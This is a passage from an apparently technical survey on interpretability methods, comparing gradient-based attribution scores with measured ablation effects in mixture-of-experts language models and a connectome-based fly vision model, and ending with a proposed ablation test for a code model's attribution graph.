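A large router gate does not show that the prediction depends on the expert, either. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ablated the active expert with the largest weight and the one with the smallest at 200 token positions per layer. Of the 15 layers they tested across three models, removing the largest-weight expert did reliably more damage in only one, the last layer of OLMoE, a 16-layer model that runs eight of its 64 experts. In the earlier OLMoE layers where they removed several experts at once, removing the seven with the largest weights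 raised the average loss by less than 0.083, an increase that would multiply the right token's probability by about 0.92. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431, a factor of about 0.65. The loss on individual tokens may have changed more than these averages.

A router gate of 0 also does not show that an expert would be useless. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the router's choices with sampled alternatives that use the same amount of compute in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*. On fragile tokens in hard reasoning problems, they consistently found alternatives that gave the next token of a verified solution a higher probability. Training rarely corrects such choices because the prediction loss depends only on the experts that ran.

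The choice of expert and its weight also have separate effects. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, forced experts associated with religion into the selected sets in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. At a weight of 0.42, about what a top-ranked expert normally gets, religious words became 3.45 times as likely as in the normal model. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, they became no more likely, and random experts did not raise the probability at any weight. Scaling an expert's mask changes only how strongly that expert acts, so testing the router's choice requires substituting a different expert.

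### Three experts, two of them running

Suppose a layer runs two of its three experts. At full weight, experts 1, 2 and 3 would add 2, 6 and −4 to the target logit, and their router scores are 2, 1 and 0.5. The layer runs experts 1 and 2 with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the logit is 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 6 = 3.08.

Slightly changing expert 3's mask or score has no effect, so its derivatives are 0. Likewise, in training, usually only the selected experts contribute gradients to the router. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes a workaround that sends gradients to all the experts by ignoring the selection step in the backward pass, but those gradients are not derivatives of the model's output.

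Now suppose that replacing an expert in an earlier layer raises expert 3's score from 0.5 to 1.5 and changes nothing else. We can make the change gradually.

| Score of expert 3 | Experts that run | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 3.08 |
| Just below 1 | 1 and 2 | 3.08 |
| Just above 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 1 and 3 | −0.27 |

The logit falls by 3.34 in total. The derivative at the start is 0, so the plain gradient predicts no change. Integrated gradients pick up the slope after the switch, which accounts for a fall of 0.65, but miss the jump of 2.69. Using more points doesn't help, because the jump does not appear in the slope on either side. If f(t) is the logit along such a path, then

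f(1) − f(0) = ∫₀¹ f′(t) dt + the sum of the jumps,

so the scores fall short of completeness by exactly the sum of the jumps. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which presents this kind of layer, mentions its "theoretically scary discontinuities" but reports no trouble from them in practice.

Ablation also needs a more exact definition in these models, because removing expert 2 lowers the logit by 1.61 if the gate weights stay fixed, by 1.08 if expert 1 gets all the weight, and by 2.17 if expert 3 replaces expert 2.

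*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested integrated gradients for completeness in OLMoE by measuring the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in logit. The test used 60 questions and a path that scaled the token vectors up from zero. When the routers chose experts afresh at each point on the path, the median gap was 56 per cent of the change in logit with 20 points, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. When the routers kept the experts chosen on the real prompt, the median gap fell from 37 per cent with 50 points to 17 per cent with 200.

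Integrated gradients on gates would probably have the same problem in an MoE model. As the masks rise from 0, the residual stream changes, and later routers may switch experts several times. The scores could still be useful for ranking. In Nguyen's tests, for 91 per cent of the predictions, removing tokens in order of their scores did more damage than removing them in random order. The size of the completeness gap was a poor predictor of how well the ranking worked.

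### Replacing one expert with another

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the predicted and measured effects of replacing experts. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which run eight of 256 and eight of 128 experts per layer, respectively, on 158 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. For each question, they measured the logit of the reference answer minus the logit of its strongest competitor, and kept the same two tokens throughout.

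At the last token of the prompt, Xu and colleagues replaced one of a layer's eight active experts with one of the 16 highest-scoring inactive experts. The expert they removed ranked first, fourth or eighth among the eight. The model then computed new weights for the edited set. Xu and colleagues chose three layers and made such replacements in one, two or all three of them. All other layers chose their experts as usual, so later ones could respond to the change.

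The derivative-based estimates work as follows.

1. At each edited layer, run both the original and the edited set of experts on the current input, and blend their outputs as (1 − t) × original + t × edited. Let t rise from 0 to 1 in all the edited layers together.
2. Call the resulting logit difference f(t). The true effect is f(1) − f(0), which a direct run of the edited model measures.
3. For a first-order estimate, take f′(0). Integrated gradients with five points average f′ at t = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.
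4. For a second-order estimate, add Zhang and Wang's curvature term: f′(0) + ½f″(0). The five-step version does this separately on each fifth of the path:

Σⱼ [f′(j/5)/5 + f″(j/5)/50], for j = 0, …, 4.

When two layers change together, f″ contains the curvature in each layer plus twice the mixed derivative, which measures their interaction. For example, we can remove both components of the chain circuit by setting both masks to 1 − t. Then f(t) = 6(1 − t)², so f′(0) = −12 and f″(0) = 12. The first-order estimate is −12, while the second-order estimate is −12 + 6 = −6, the true joint effect. For the backup circuit, f(t) = 6(1 − t²), so the first-order estimate is 0 and the second-order estimate is −6, which is again exact.

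### Integrated Hessians and other uses of curvature

Second derivatives can also score pairs of components. Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced for input features, apply integrated gradients to the integrated-gradients scores themselves. With gates in place of inputs, the interaction score for two different components is

Bᵢⱼ = gᵢgⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²F/∂mᵢ∂mⱼ (αβg) dα dβ.

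The mixed derivative is 6 in the chain and −6 in the backup circuit, and the average of αβ is ¼, so the interaction scores are 1.5 and −1.5. Integrated gradients give every component in both circuits a score of 3, but Integrated Hessians distinguish the two circuits.

They are less suitable for predicting an ablation because, by Zhang and Wang's calculation, they give the second derivatives only half the weight that an accurate correction needs. They also fail in networks made of straight-line pieces, whose second derivatives are 0 almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing each sharp corner with a smooth curve, which barely changes the output. Smoothing a router's choice in the same way would mean running experts that the original model leaves out.

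*Redundancy Meets Synergy* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses curvature to decide which experts to delete permanently. In its example, the loss rises by 100(m₁ − 1)² + (m₂ − 1)², where each m is 1 if the expert is intact and 0 if it is removed. Both gradients are 0 at the intact model, although removing expert 1 raises the loss by 100 and removing expert 2 raises it by 1. A positive mixed derivative of the loss means two experts are redundant, as in the backup circuit, and a negative one means they depend on each other.

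Lin and colleagues save compute by estimating second derivatives from products of first derivatives, averaged over many texts. If their example described the loss on a single text, those products would also be 0, so the shortcut can help only when individual texts have nonzero gradients. Lin and colleagues also keep the router's original weights fixed when scoring experts, so the scores do not include changes in routing.

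### What the second-order terms add

The table gives the average error, in logits, on the MMLU-Pro questions. Each method predicted the effects of the same 13 interventions per question, nine with one replacement and four with several.

| Prediction | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.122 | 0.300 |
| First order | 0.068 | 0.148 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | 0.063 | 0.116 |
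| Second order, one step | 0.063 | 0.121 |
| Second order, five steps | 0.063 | 0.114 |
| Second order plus routing correction | 0.025 | 0.060 |

The top row equals the average size of the true effects, so the first-order estimate's error is about half that size. Adding second derivatives to five-point integrated gradients lowers the error by only 0.3 to 5 per cent across the two models and three collections.

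Second-order estimates help more with combinations. Xu and colleagues tested 32 combinations of two or three replacements on 24 questions. The one-step second-order estimate had a lower error than the first-order estimate, by 16 per cent on Qwen and 28 per cent on Gemma. It also identified more of the five combinations with the largest effects, finding 66 per cent of them on Qwen and 72 per cent on Gemma, compared with 54 and 63 per cent for the first-order estimate.

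Interactions between the replacements are large. On Qwen, where the average joint effect was 0.108 logits, adding up the measured effects of the single replacements gave an average error of 0.048. The five-step estimate takes these interactions into account but had a higher error of 0.055, so most of its error must come from something other than the interactions.

### Free and fixed routing

To find the cause, Xu and colleagues reran the same 32 combinations with the later layers kept on their original experts, though the experts' weights could still change. The error of the five-step estimate fell from 0.055 to 0.0002 on Qwen and from 0.122 to 0.0014 on Gemma. With free routing, using 20 steps instead of five barely changed the error. The missing part therefore behaves like the jump in the example with three experts.

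At least one later layer switched experts in 92 per cent of the Qwen combinations and 84 per cent of the Gemma ones. These switches changed the effects of individual combinations considerably. On Qwen, the effects with free and fixed routing differed by 0.058 logits on average, more than half the average effect. But the switches increased some effects and reduced others, so the average size changed little. With fixed routing it was 91 per cent of its free-routing value on Qwen and 93 per cent on Gemma.

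The five-step estimate missed the free-routing effect by almost the same amount, 0.055. In practice, it predicted the fixed-routing effect, even though it recomputed the routing at every point on the path.

Fixing the later experts changes the causal question. With fixed routing, the result measures how a replacement affects the computation in the original experts, while free routing also includes the effect of bringing in other experts. Free routing is therefore needed to find out what happens when an expert is removed from a working model. Fixed routing suits the narrower question of how the experts that ran produced this prediction. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar choice when they freeze attention patterns, so their graphs leave out effects that pass through changes in those patterns.

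### Predicting the switches

Xu and colleagues' own method estimates the contribution of the switches and adds it to the one-step second-order estimate:

predicted effect = f′(0) + ½f″(0) + S(free) − S(fixed).

Both S terms come from a simplified model of the network, built from one unedited run for each prompt. It stores the router scores, the outputs of all candidate experts (including those that did not run), and the derivatives that link each layer's output to later router scores and to the logit difference. Given a replacement, it predicts the new scores at the next router, applies the actual selection rule, and carries the result forward layer by layer. S(free) reselects experts in later layers, while S(fixed) keeps the original ones, so their difference estimates the effect of switching.

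This correction lowered the five-step estimate's error by 60 to 63 per cent on Qwen and by 22 to 47 per cent on Gemma, depending on the question collection. It also found 79 per cent of Qwen's five most influential combinations, compared with 63 per cent for the five-step estimate. No part of it is fitted to measured effects.

The remaining error is about a fifth of the average effect on MMLU-Pro. One reason may be that the simplified model uses expert outputs from the unedited run, which become less accurate as the replacement changes the experts' inputs. Numerical precision also matters. The main results use 32-bit numbers, while in earlier 16-bit runs the correction reduced the error only from 0.128 to 0.120 on Qwen and from 0.163 to 0.140 on Gemma.

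At present, measuring the effects directly is much faster than predicting them. For 32 combinations on Qwen, the edited runs took 2.3 seconds, while the five-step estimate took 220. The corrected method took 44 seconds for the second-order estimates and another 67 to build the simplified model. Gradients don't save time here as they usually do, because each combination has its own path and needs its own derivatives. At the measured speed, running all 117,504 possible pairs and triples of replacements in the three layers would take about 2.4 hours per question and measure their effects exactly.

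## A model of fly vision in which every connection was ablated

Attribution scores are easiest to check in a network small enough that every part can be ablated. In *FlyHack*, a single-author preprint, Dhawan (2026) ablated every connection in a model of the fruit fly's visual system with 604 adjustable connection strengths, and compared the measured effects with scores from integrated gradients and a first-order method. How well the scores match the measured effects depends heavily on what replaces the ablated connection's signal.

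### 604 connections and 20 tests

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built the model from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections between them. The current that one neuron sends to another is

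current = w × sign × number of synapses × f(V),

where V is the sending neuron's voltage and f is 0 below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. The synapse counts come from the connectome, and the signs come mostly from data on the neurotransmitters that each cell type releases. An excitatory connection has a positive sign and raises the receiving neuron's voltage, while an inhibitory one lowers it. Training sets the strength w, and all neuron pairs of the same two types share one value. The connectome links 604 such pairs of types, and Dhawan calls each of them a connection.

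Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model to estimate motion in clips from an animated film. A small decoder network reads the activity of 34 cell types and outputs the direction and speed of motion. Dhawan tested two behaviours in each of ten versions, for 20 combinations. The forward behaviour is the motion the decoder estimates in the true direction when a striped pattern drifts past. For the reversed behaviour, the pattern moves in steps, and its dark and bright stripes swap at every step. All ten versions then estimate motion in the direction opposite to the steps, and Dhawan measured its strength.

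If M is the measured motion, the effect of connection j is

eⱼ = (M(intact) − M(without j)) / M(intact).

Dhawan ran every intervention three times and took medians, which required 604 × 20 × 3 = 36,240 ablation runs for one replacement value. The same 20 connections had the largest effects in every repeat, but the order of those with effects near zero varied. The reversed behaviour is a harder test, because in six of the ten versions M is at most about 2 per cent of its value for the forward behaviour, so numerical noise matters more.

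### Three replacement values

"Without j" can mean several things, and Dhawan treats each one as a separate causal question.

| Replacement | What the connection delivers | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | no current | dependence on the connection carrying any current at all |
| Held-out mean | its average current over six other movies | dependence on how its current on this movie differs from its usual level |
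| Counterfactual | its current, frame by frame, from the movie used for the other behaviour | dependence on what distinguishes the two movies |

Which connections matter most in this model depends on the replacement used in the ablation. A connection with the same steady current on every movie, for example, may matter under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. On average, only 6.6 connections were in the top 20 under all three replacements for the forward behaviour, and 5.3 for the reversed one.

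The six movies behind the held-out mean show patterns moving in three directions other than the target direction. Dhawan also tried each connection's average current on the target movie, but that average contains information about the movie. A search looked for a few connections that could reproduce the model's output on at least six of eight test movies when all the others were replaced with these averages. It succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections kept. Only three of the 16 sets contained any route from the light-sensitive cells to the decoder, so in the other 13 the information about the movie must have come from the replacement currents.

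### Matching the path to the replacement

Integrated gradients for zero ablation scale all 604 strengths together from 0 to their trained values, just as the method for gates scales all the masks. For the other two replacements, the path also has to add the replacement currents as it turns the connections down. Let rⱼ be the replacement current of connection j and R the sum of all these currents. At each point α, Dhawan sets

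strengths = αw, and input to the neurons = x + (1 − α)R,

where x is the normal external input. At α = 0 every connection delivers only its replacement current, and at α = 1 the network is intact. By the chain rule, the score of connection j is

Aⱼ = ∫₀¹ [wⱼ × ∂M/∂wⱼ − ⟨∂M/∂x, rⱼ⟩] dα.

The angle brackets mean that we multiply each neuron's replacement current by the sensitivity of M to that neuron's input and add up the products. Dhawan evaluated the integral at 20 midpoints, α = 0.025, 0.075, …, 0.975. The first-order method, edge attribution patching (EAP), evaluates the expression in square brackets only once, in the intact network.

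For example, suppose a connection delivers a current of 10 on the target movie and 7 on average, and each unit of current raises M by 2. Its score for zero ablation is 2 × 10 = 20. The matched score for mean ablation is 20 − 2 × 7 = 6, which is the true effect of substituting the average.

### Agreement with the measured effects

The table compares the scores with the measured effects. The rank correlations cover all 604 connections. AUROC is the chance that a connection from the true top 20 gets a higher score than one from outside it, so random scores would give 0.5. The last column shows how many of each method's top 20 are in the true top 20.

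| Method | Score built for | Tested against | Rank correlation, forward | Rank correlation, reversed | AUROC | True top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | zero | zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 | 9.5 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 | 8.8 |
| Integrated gradients | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 | 10.1 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | counterfactual | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.927 | 9.1 |
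| Integrated gradients | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 | 9.8 |
| EAP | zero | zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 10.0 |
| EAP | zero | held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 9.7 |
| EAP | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 13.1 |
| EAP | zero | counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 9.6 |
| EAP | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 11.4 |

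For the held-out mean, matching raises EAP's average rank correlation from 0.126 to 0.872, but its AUROC only from 0.933 to 0.970. Dhawan concludes that scores built for zero ablation still identify important connections under other replacements, but that their sizes are meaningful only for zero ablation.

An example with five connections shows how this can happen. Each effect is the sensitivity of M to the current, multiplied by the change in current.

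| Connection | Sensitivity | Current on this movie | Average current | Effect of zeroing | Effect of substituting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 7 | 20 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| D | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.1 | 6 | 8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

A, B and C have the three largest effects in absolute value under both replacements, because sensitivity does not depend on the replacement and is low for D and E. But A and B swap ranks, the effect of C changes sign, and zeroing A has more than three times the effect of replacing it with the mean. The rank correlation between the last two columns is only 0.6.

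Rank correlation also depends on the order of all 604 connections, which form 182,106 pairs. AUROC considers only the 11,680 pairs with one connection inside the true top 20 and the other outside, so it ignores the order within either group. The mismatch affects the order of important connections as well as negligible ones. When Dhawan restricted the comparison to connections with large true effects, EAP's rank correlation was only 0.132 without matching, compared with 0.783 with it. A mismatched score can therefore help someone choose which connections to ablate, but it is a poor guide to the order or size of their effects.

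### The connections that attribution missed

Dhawan counts a miss when a connection in the true top 20 falls outside a method's top 40, so 400 misses are possible across the 20 combinations. With both methods matched to the held-out mean, integrated gradients missed 127 connections and EAP missed 72.

Before the runs, Dhawan predicted that inhibitory connections would be overrepresented among the misses. This was plausible because, if inhibition holds a cell well below its threshold, weakening the connection slightly has no effect, so the gradient is 0, but removing the connection may activate the cell. Inhibitory connections made up 44.1 per cent of those missed by integrated gradients and 50.0 per cent of those missed by EAP. The right comparison is with the true top 20, where 43 to 46 per cent of connections are inhibitory, rather than with all connections, where 37.7 per cent are. The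 share for integrated gradients falls within the top-20 range, and the excess for EAP is about four connections out of 72, which could easily be chance.

An earlier version of the test seemed to confirm the prediction. It used scores built for zero ablation but measured effects with the average current from the target movie. Integrated gradients missed 166 connections, 56.0 per cent of them inhibitory, and EAP missed 149, 63.1 per cent of them inhibitory. The pattern disappeared when Dhawan used held-out averages and scores matched to the ablation.

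Integrated gradients missed more connections than EAP, although it used 20 gradients per score and EAP used one. The path is a more likely cause than too few steps, since the scores typically added up to the total change to within about 0.6 per cent of the intact output. As in the small circuits, the path changes all the connections together, while each ablation changes only one. When every connection is at half strength, a signal that crosses three in series has only an eighth of its strength, and some cells on the way may fall below their threshold. EAP takes its gradient with all the other connections intact, so it is accurate whenever M responds almost linearly to one connection's strength. The high rank correlations for matched EAP suggest that this is often true here.

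*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. For the six layers of Pythia-70M, the measured effects of mean ablation had a correlation of 0.05 with first-order estimates and 0.98 with integrated gradients. But McCann moved one component at a time, and integrating along that path gives the ablation effect exactly, so McCann treats the agreement as a check on the calculation. Another difference is that McCann measured the training loss, whose gradient is small and noisy near the end of training, while Dhawan measured the decoder's output, whose gradient has no such reason to be small.

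Knowing the effect of ablating each connection on its own is not enough to identify a working circuit. Dhawan kept the highest-ranked connections, set the rest to zero, and tested whether the model still gave the right output on at least six of eight movies. Meeting that threshold took a median of 320 connections when they were ranked by their true effects, the same number when ranked by integrated gradients, and all 604 when ranked by EAP, although EAP best predicts the effects of single ablations.

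### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Dhawan fixed the replacement values in advance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the component always outputs a.

The loss measures how much the predictions differ from the intact model's, averaged over the texts in a chosen task. Optimal ablation measures how well the rest of the model, left unchanged, could do the task without any information from this component.

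Li and Janson distinguish two ways ablation does harm. Deletion removes information the model needs, while spoofing inserts false information. Suppose a component outputs 10 on the 20 per cent of texts that contain a date and 0 on the rest, and a later neuron signals a date whenever this value is above 1. The component's mean output is 2, so mean ablation makes the neuron signal a date on every text, which is wrong 80 per cent of the time. Replacing the output with 0 instead makes the neuron wrong only on the 20 per cent of texts that contain dates. Deletion therefore accounts for 20 percentage points of the error under mean ablation, and spoofing accounts for the other 60.

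No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than optimal ablation, which uses the constant with the lowest expected loss. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, so it cannot be lower than the loss from the best one. In GPT-2 small on the name task, the loss from optimal ablation for the median component was 11.1 per cent of the loss from zero ablation and 33.0 per cent of the loss from mean ablation. The ranking of components by optimal ablation correlated at 0.907 with the ranking from counterfactual prompts, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

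The disadvantage is that the constant must be optimised, and its best value changes with the set of ablated components. Later work therefore often learns the constants for a fixed purpose. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used optimal ablation and two other replacements to test the known 26-head circuit for the name task. They measured how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

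| Replacement outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Values from a prompt with three different names | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal constants | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% |

Optimal constants preserve the model's correct predictions best and its errors worst. One likely reason is that errors are rare on this task (225 of 26,000 prompts in one test set), so constants that minimise the average loss mainly have to suit the prompts that the model gets right. Although these constants do the least harm on average, they are therefore a poor choice for explaining why the model made a particular mistake.

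### From the fly model to language models

The ranking of the two methods may not carry over to transformers. The fly model has no softmax attention or normalisation, both of which can make a single gradient misleading in a transformer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that integrated gradients along blended prompts generally did best. Unlike Dhawan's path, theirs leaves every component in place. Dhawan's results come from ten versions of one architecture, tested mostly on simple striped patterns, so they may not hold even for other models of vision.

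A complete set of ablations is also impractical for most language models. Mueller and colleagues found that patching every edge took too long in their larger models. Where this was feasible, it did not always produce the best circuits. On the name task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, patching every edge had an error of 0.49, compared with 0.15 for EAP, although they had to use fewer examples for it.

The need to match the replacement does carry over. Mueller and colleagues tested all their circuits with values from counterfactual prompts. On the name task in GPT-2 small, EAP circuits had an error of 0.03 when the scores also used counterfactual values, 0.29 when they used means and 0.30 when they used optimal constants. The results of real ablations also depend on the replacement. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the score for identifying backup heads by single ablation rises from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753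 with means. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with means to check whether its findings hold.

Learned gates allow the same correction. If component i normally outputs vᵢ and its mask blends this with a fixed replacement vᵢ′, the matched score is

Aᵢ = gᵢ × ∫₀¹ ⟨∂F/∂outputᵢ, vᵢ − vᵢ′⟩ dα,

where vᵢ and the derivative both take their values at each point on the path. With vᵢ′ = 0, this is the original formula for integrated gradients on gates, so those scores correspond to zero ablation. Anyone who plans to test them by mean ablation should first recompute them with the mean as vᵢ′.

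## An ablation experiment for the code model

Kai's graph for "pub use crate::" highlights the subcomponents that supposedly make the fine-tuned model predict "config". The experiment below is a proposal for the ablation test that the graph still lacks. Checking only whether the predicted token changes, as Kai suggests, would be too coarse, because a subcomponent can contribute to "config" without deciding the top token, and general damage to the model can change the top token too. A graded measure avoids this problem:

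F = z("config") − z("error").

F is at most zero in the base model, whose top token is "error", and positive in the fine-tuned model. A third token could overtake both "error" and "config", so we also record the log-odds of "config". Fine-tuning raised these from at most −3.20 to −1.05, so an ablation that fully undoes the effect of fine-tuning should lower them by about 2.2 or more.

Suppose the graph highlights 200 circles. Each circle is one subcomponent at one token, so a subcomponent active at both "pub" and "::" counts twice. We publish this list and all the thresholds below in a dated file before the first ablation.

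### Checking the joined system and the code

Kai trained its eight decompositions separately, and they may not work when joined. We run the prompt in four settings:

1. All masks at 1, with every remainder Δ in place. This is the fine-tuned model itself, so "config" must have a probability of 0.260. Any other value means there is a bug.
2. All masks at 1, with Δ removed.
3. Masks equal to the gates, with Δ removed.
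4. Twenty sets of random masks between the gates and 1, with Δ removed.

In the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, removing Δ alone raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, so the masks caused nearly all of the increase in loss in their masked runs. If "config" already disappears in setting 2 of this experiment, Δ contains too much of the computation. If it disappears only in setting 3 or 4, the gates are the cause.

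A tolerance of 0.5 in log-odds would accept probabilities between 0.18 and 0.37. A much higher probability also fails the check, because the joined system then lacks whatever lowers the probability of "config" in the real model. If the check fails, the scores describe a network that does not make this prediction in the same way as the real model, and the eight layers need training together before anyone tests the graph.

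The ablations themselves take place in the complete fine-tuned model. If x is the input to a matrix W at the chosen token, we replace its output Wx with

Wx − Uᵢ(Vᵢᵀx − cᵢ).

Here cᵢ is 0 for zero ablation and the average of Vᵢᵀx for mean ablation. The value of x has to come from the current run. If an earlier ablation lowers Vᵢᵀx from 5 to 2, subtracting a stored 5Uᵢ would leave −3Uᵢ instead of 0.

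Before any ablation, we run automatic tests like Huang's, which check that the code changes only the intended part of the activations and that switching the ablation off restores the original output exactly. Here the tests should also confirm that nothing changes at earlier tokens.

### Scores that match the ablation

Next we recompute the integrated gradients for F, because Kai attributed only the logit of the predicted token. The main test should use mean ablation, which replaces an output with its average, so that deleting a constant output does not count as an effect. We must then use the same averages as the baseline for the scores, as in the fly model.

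The averages should come from Rust code that does not contain "pub use crate::", or they would put information about the prompt back into the model. Because "pub" is the first token, it needs separate averages from the first tokens of other texts. Bushnaq and colleagues found a value subcomponent that is active almost only on the first few tokens of a text, and an average over all positions would be wrong for it.

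We also compute the plain gradient at the intact model, multiplied by the same change in output. This takes only one backward pass, and in the fly model it predicted single ablations better than integrated gradients did. If it also does better here, integrated gradients are the wrong method for choosing what to ablate.

### One subcomponent at a time

We remove each highlighted subcomponent at its own token and record Dᵢ, the drop in F. We compare Dᵢ with the score Aᵢ in three ways.

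To compare rankings, we compute the rank correlation between the scores and the effects, and count how many of the ten largest effects are among the ten highest scores. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports the same kind of count.

If the scores have the right signs, removing a lime circle should lower F and removing a copper one should raise it. The agreement expected by chance depends on how many scores and effects are positive, so it may not be 50 per cent. If 80 per cent of the scores and 80 per cent of the effects are positive, unrelated signs agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time.

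To compare the sizes of Aᵢ and Dᵢ, we use their average absolute difference and the slope of the line that best predicts Dᵢ from Aᵢ. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) made this comparison for edges and found a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in those effects.

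These measures can give different results. Scores of 4, 2 and −1 for effects of 2, 1 and −0.5 have the right order and signs but are twice the size of the effects. Integrated gradients should get many sizes wrong even if the graph contains the right subcomponents, because they divide a shared effect among all the members of a chain. Wrong sizes would therefore show only that the scores can't be read as amounts. The colours would be uninformative if the signs agreed no more often than chance, and the order of the circles would be uninformative if the rank correlation were near zero.

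Curvature may explain some of the errors in the plain-gradient scores. Zhang and Wang's second-order check would flag the affected estimates, and it takes about three times as long as a backward pass. If the check does not flag the estimates with the worst errors, curvature is a less likely explanation, and we should first look for a mistake in the code.

Rounding alone may give very small effects the wrong sign. We use 32-bit numbers, run every ablation three times if the results vary between runs, and ignore the sign of any effect smaller than that variation.

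### Matched controls

A highlighted subcomponent might matter only because it is in a sensitive layer or has a large output, so for each one we draw five controls from the unhighlighted subcomponents in the same matrix, at the same token and with similar activation strength. Bushnaq and colleagues multiply Vᵀx by the length of U to make activations comparable, and the size of this product is also the length of the vector that zero ablation removes. For mean ablation, we match on the length of U times the size of Vᵀx − c. If a matrix has too few suitable subcomponents, we can subtract a random vector of the right length instead.

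To compare the two groups, we pick one of the five controls for each highlighted subcomponent and average the absolute effects of the 200 picks. We repeat this 1,000 times without running the model again. If k of the 1,000 averages are at least as large as the average for the highlighted subcomponents, Huang's formula gives

p = (k + 1)/(1,000 + 1),

which cannot be lower than about 0.001. A large p would mean that subcomponents of the same size in the same places do as much damage, so the graph adds little to what we could learn from activation strength.

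Five controls per subcomponent are enough to support a claim about the highlighted group, but not about individual subcomponents. By chance, about one in six highlighted subcomponents, or 33 of the 200, would have a larger effect than all five of their controls. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) divide the significance level by the number of tests when they test many edges of a circuit. With this correction, 200 tests at the 5 per cent level would each need a p-value of at most 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 controls per subcomponent.

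### Looking for what the graph missed

We also need to ablate low-scoring subcomponents, because some may have roles that their scores miss, and others may score 0 only because the gate network wrongly closed their gates. We sample 100 subcomponents with open gates and low scores, and 100 with closed gates.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang divide components into equal groups by the size of their estimated effect and draw the same number from each group. This works for the open gates, but the closed gates all have a score of 0, so we divide them by activation strength instead.

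Zhang, Zheng and Wang also use the sample to correct the other estimates. On a single prompt, the errors in the estimates for many components tend to have the same sign, so adding the median sampled error to every unmeasured estimate makes most of them more accurate. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates. The same correction is worth trying on the plain-gradient scores here.

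If none of the 100 sampled subcomponents in a group has a large effect, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of the group have one. In a group of 5,000, that could still be nearly 150 subcomponents. In an example from GPT-2, Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error, so a few serious misses are a realistic possibility.

The random-subset check of Kramár and colleagues can search a whole group at once. It estimates the effect of component i as

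average effect of subsets with i − average effect of subsets without i.

Welch's t-test is then used to test the hypothesis that component i has an effect of at least θ. The smallest θ that can be rejected for every component is an upper limit on the largest miss. The estimates can be biased if the components interact, so the method could overlook two components that back each other up.

### Removing groups and keeping groups

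To find such interactions, we remove the top k lime circles together for k = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and then remove all of them. We remove the copper circles as a separate group, because their effects would otherwise cancel those of the lime ones. For each group, we compare the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. Twenty subcomponents that each lower F by 0.02 when removed alone should lower it by 0.4 when removed together, if they act independently. A joint drop of 2.0 would suggest that when only one is removed, the others compensate for it.

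We also remove 100 random groups of the same size, drawn from the matched controls. Shi and colleagues test whether removing a circuit has at least a 0.9 probability of doing more damage than removing a random one. The highlighted group passes this test at the 5 per cent level if removing it does more damage than at least 96 of the 100 random removals.

But damage from removal is not enough to identify a circuit. For two known circuits in GPT-2 small, Shi and colleagues found that replacing every activation with its value from a second prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. This did not happen with zero ablation.

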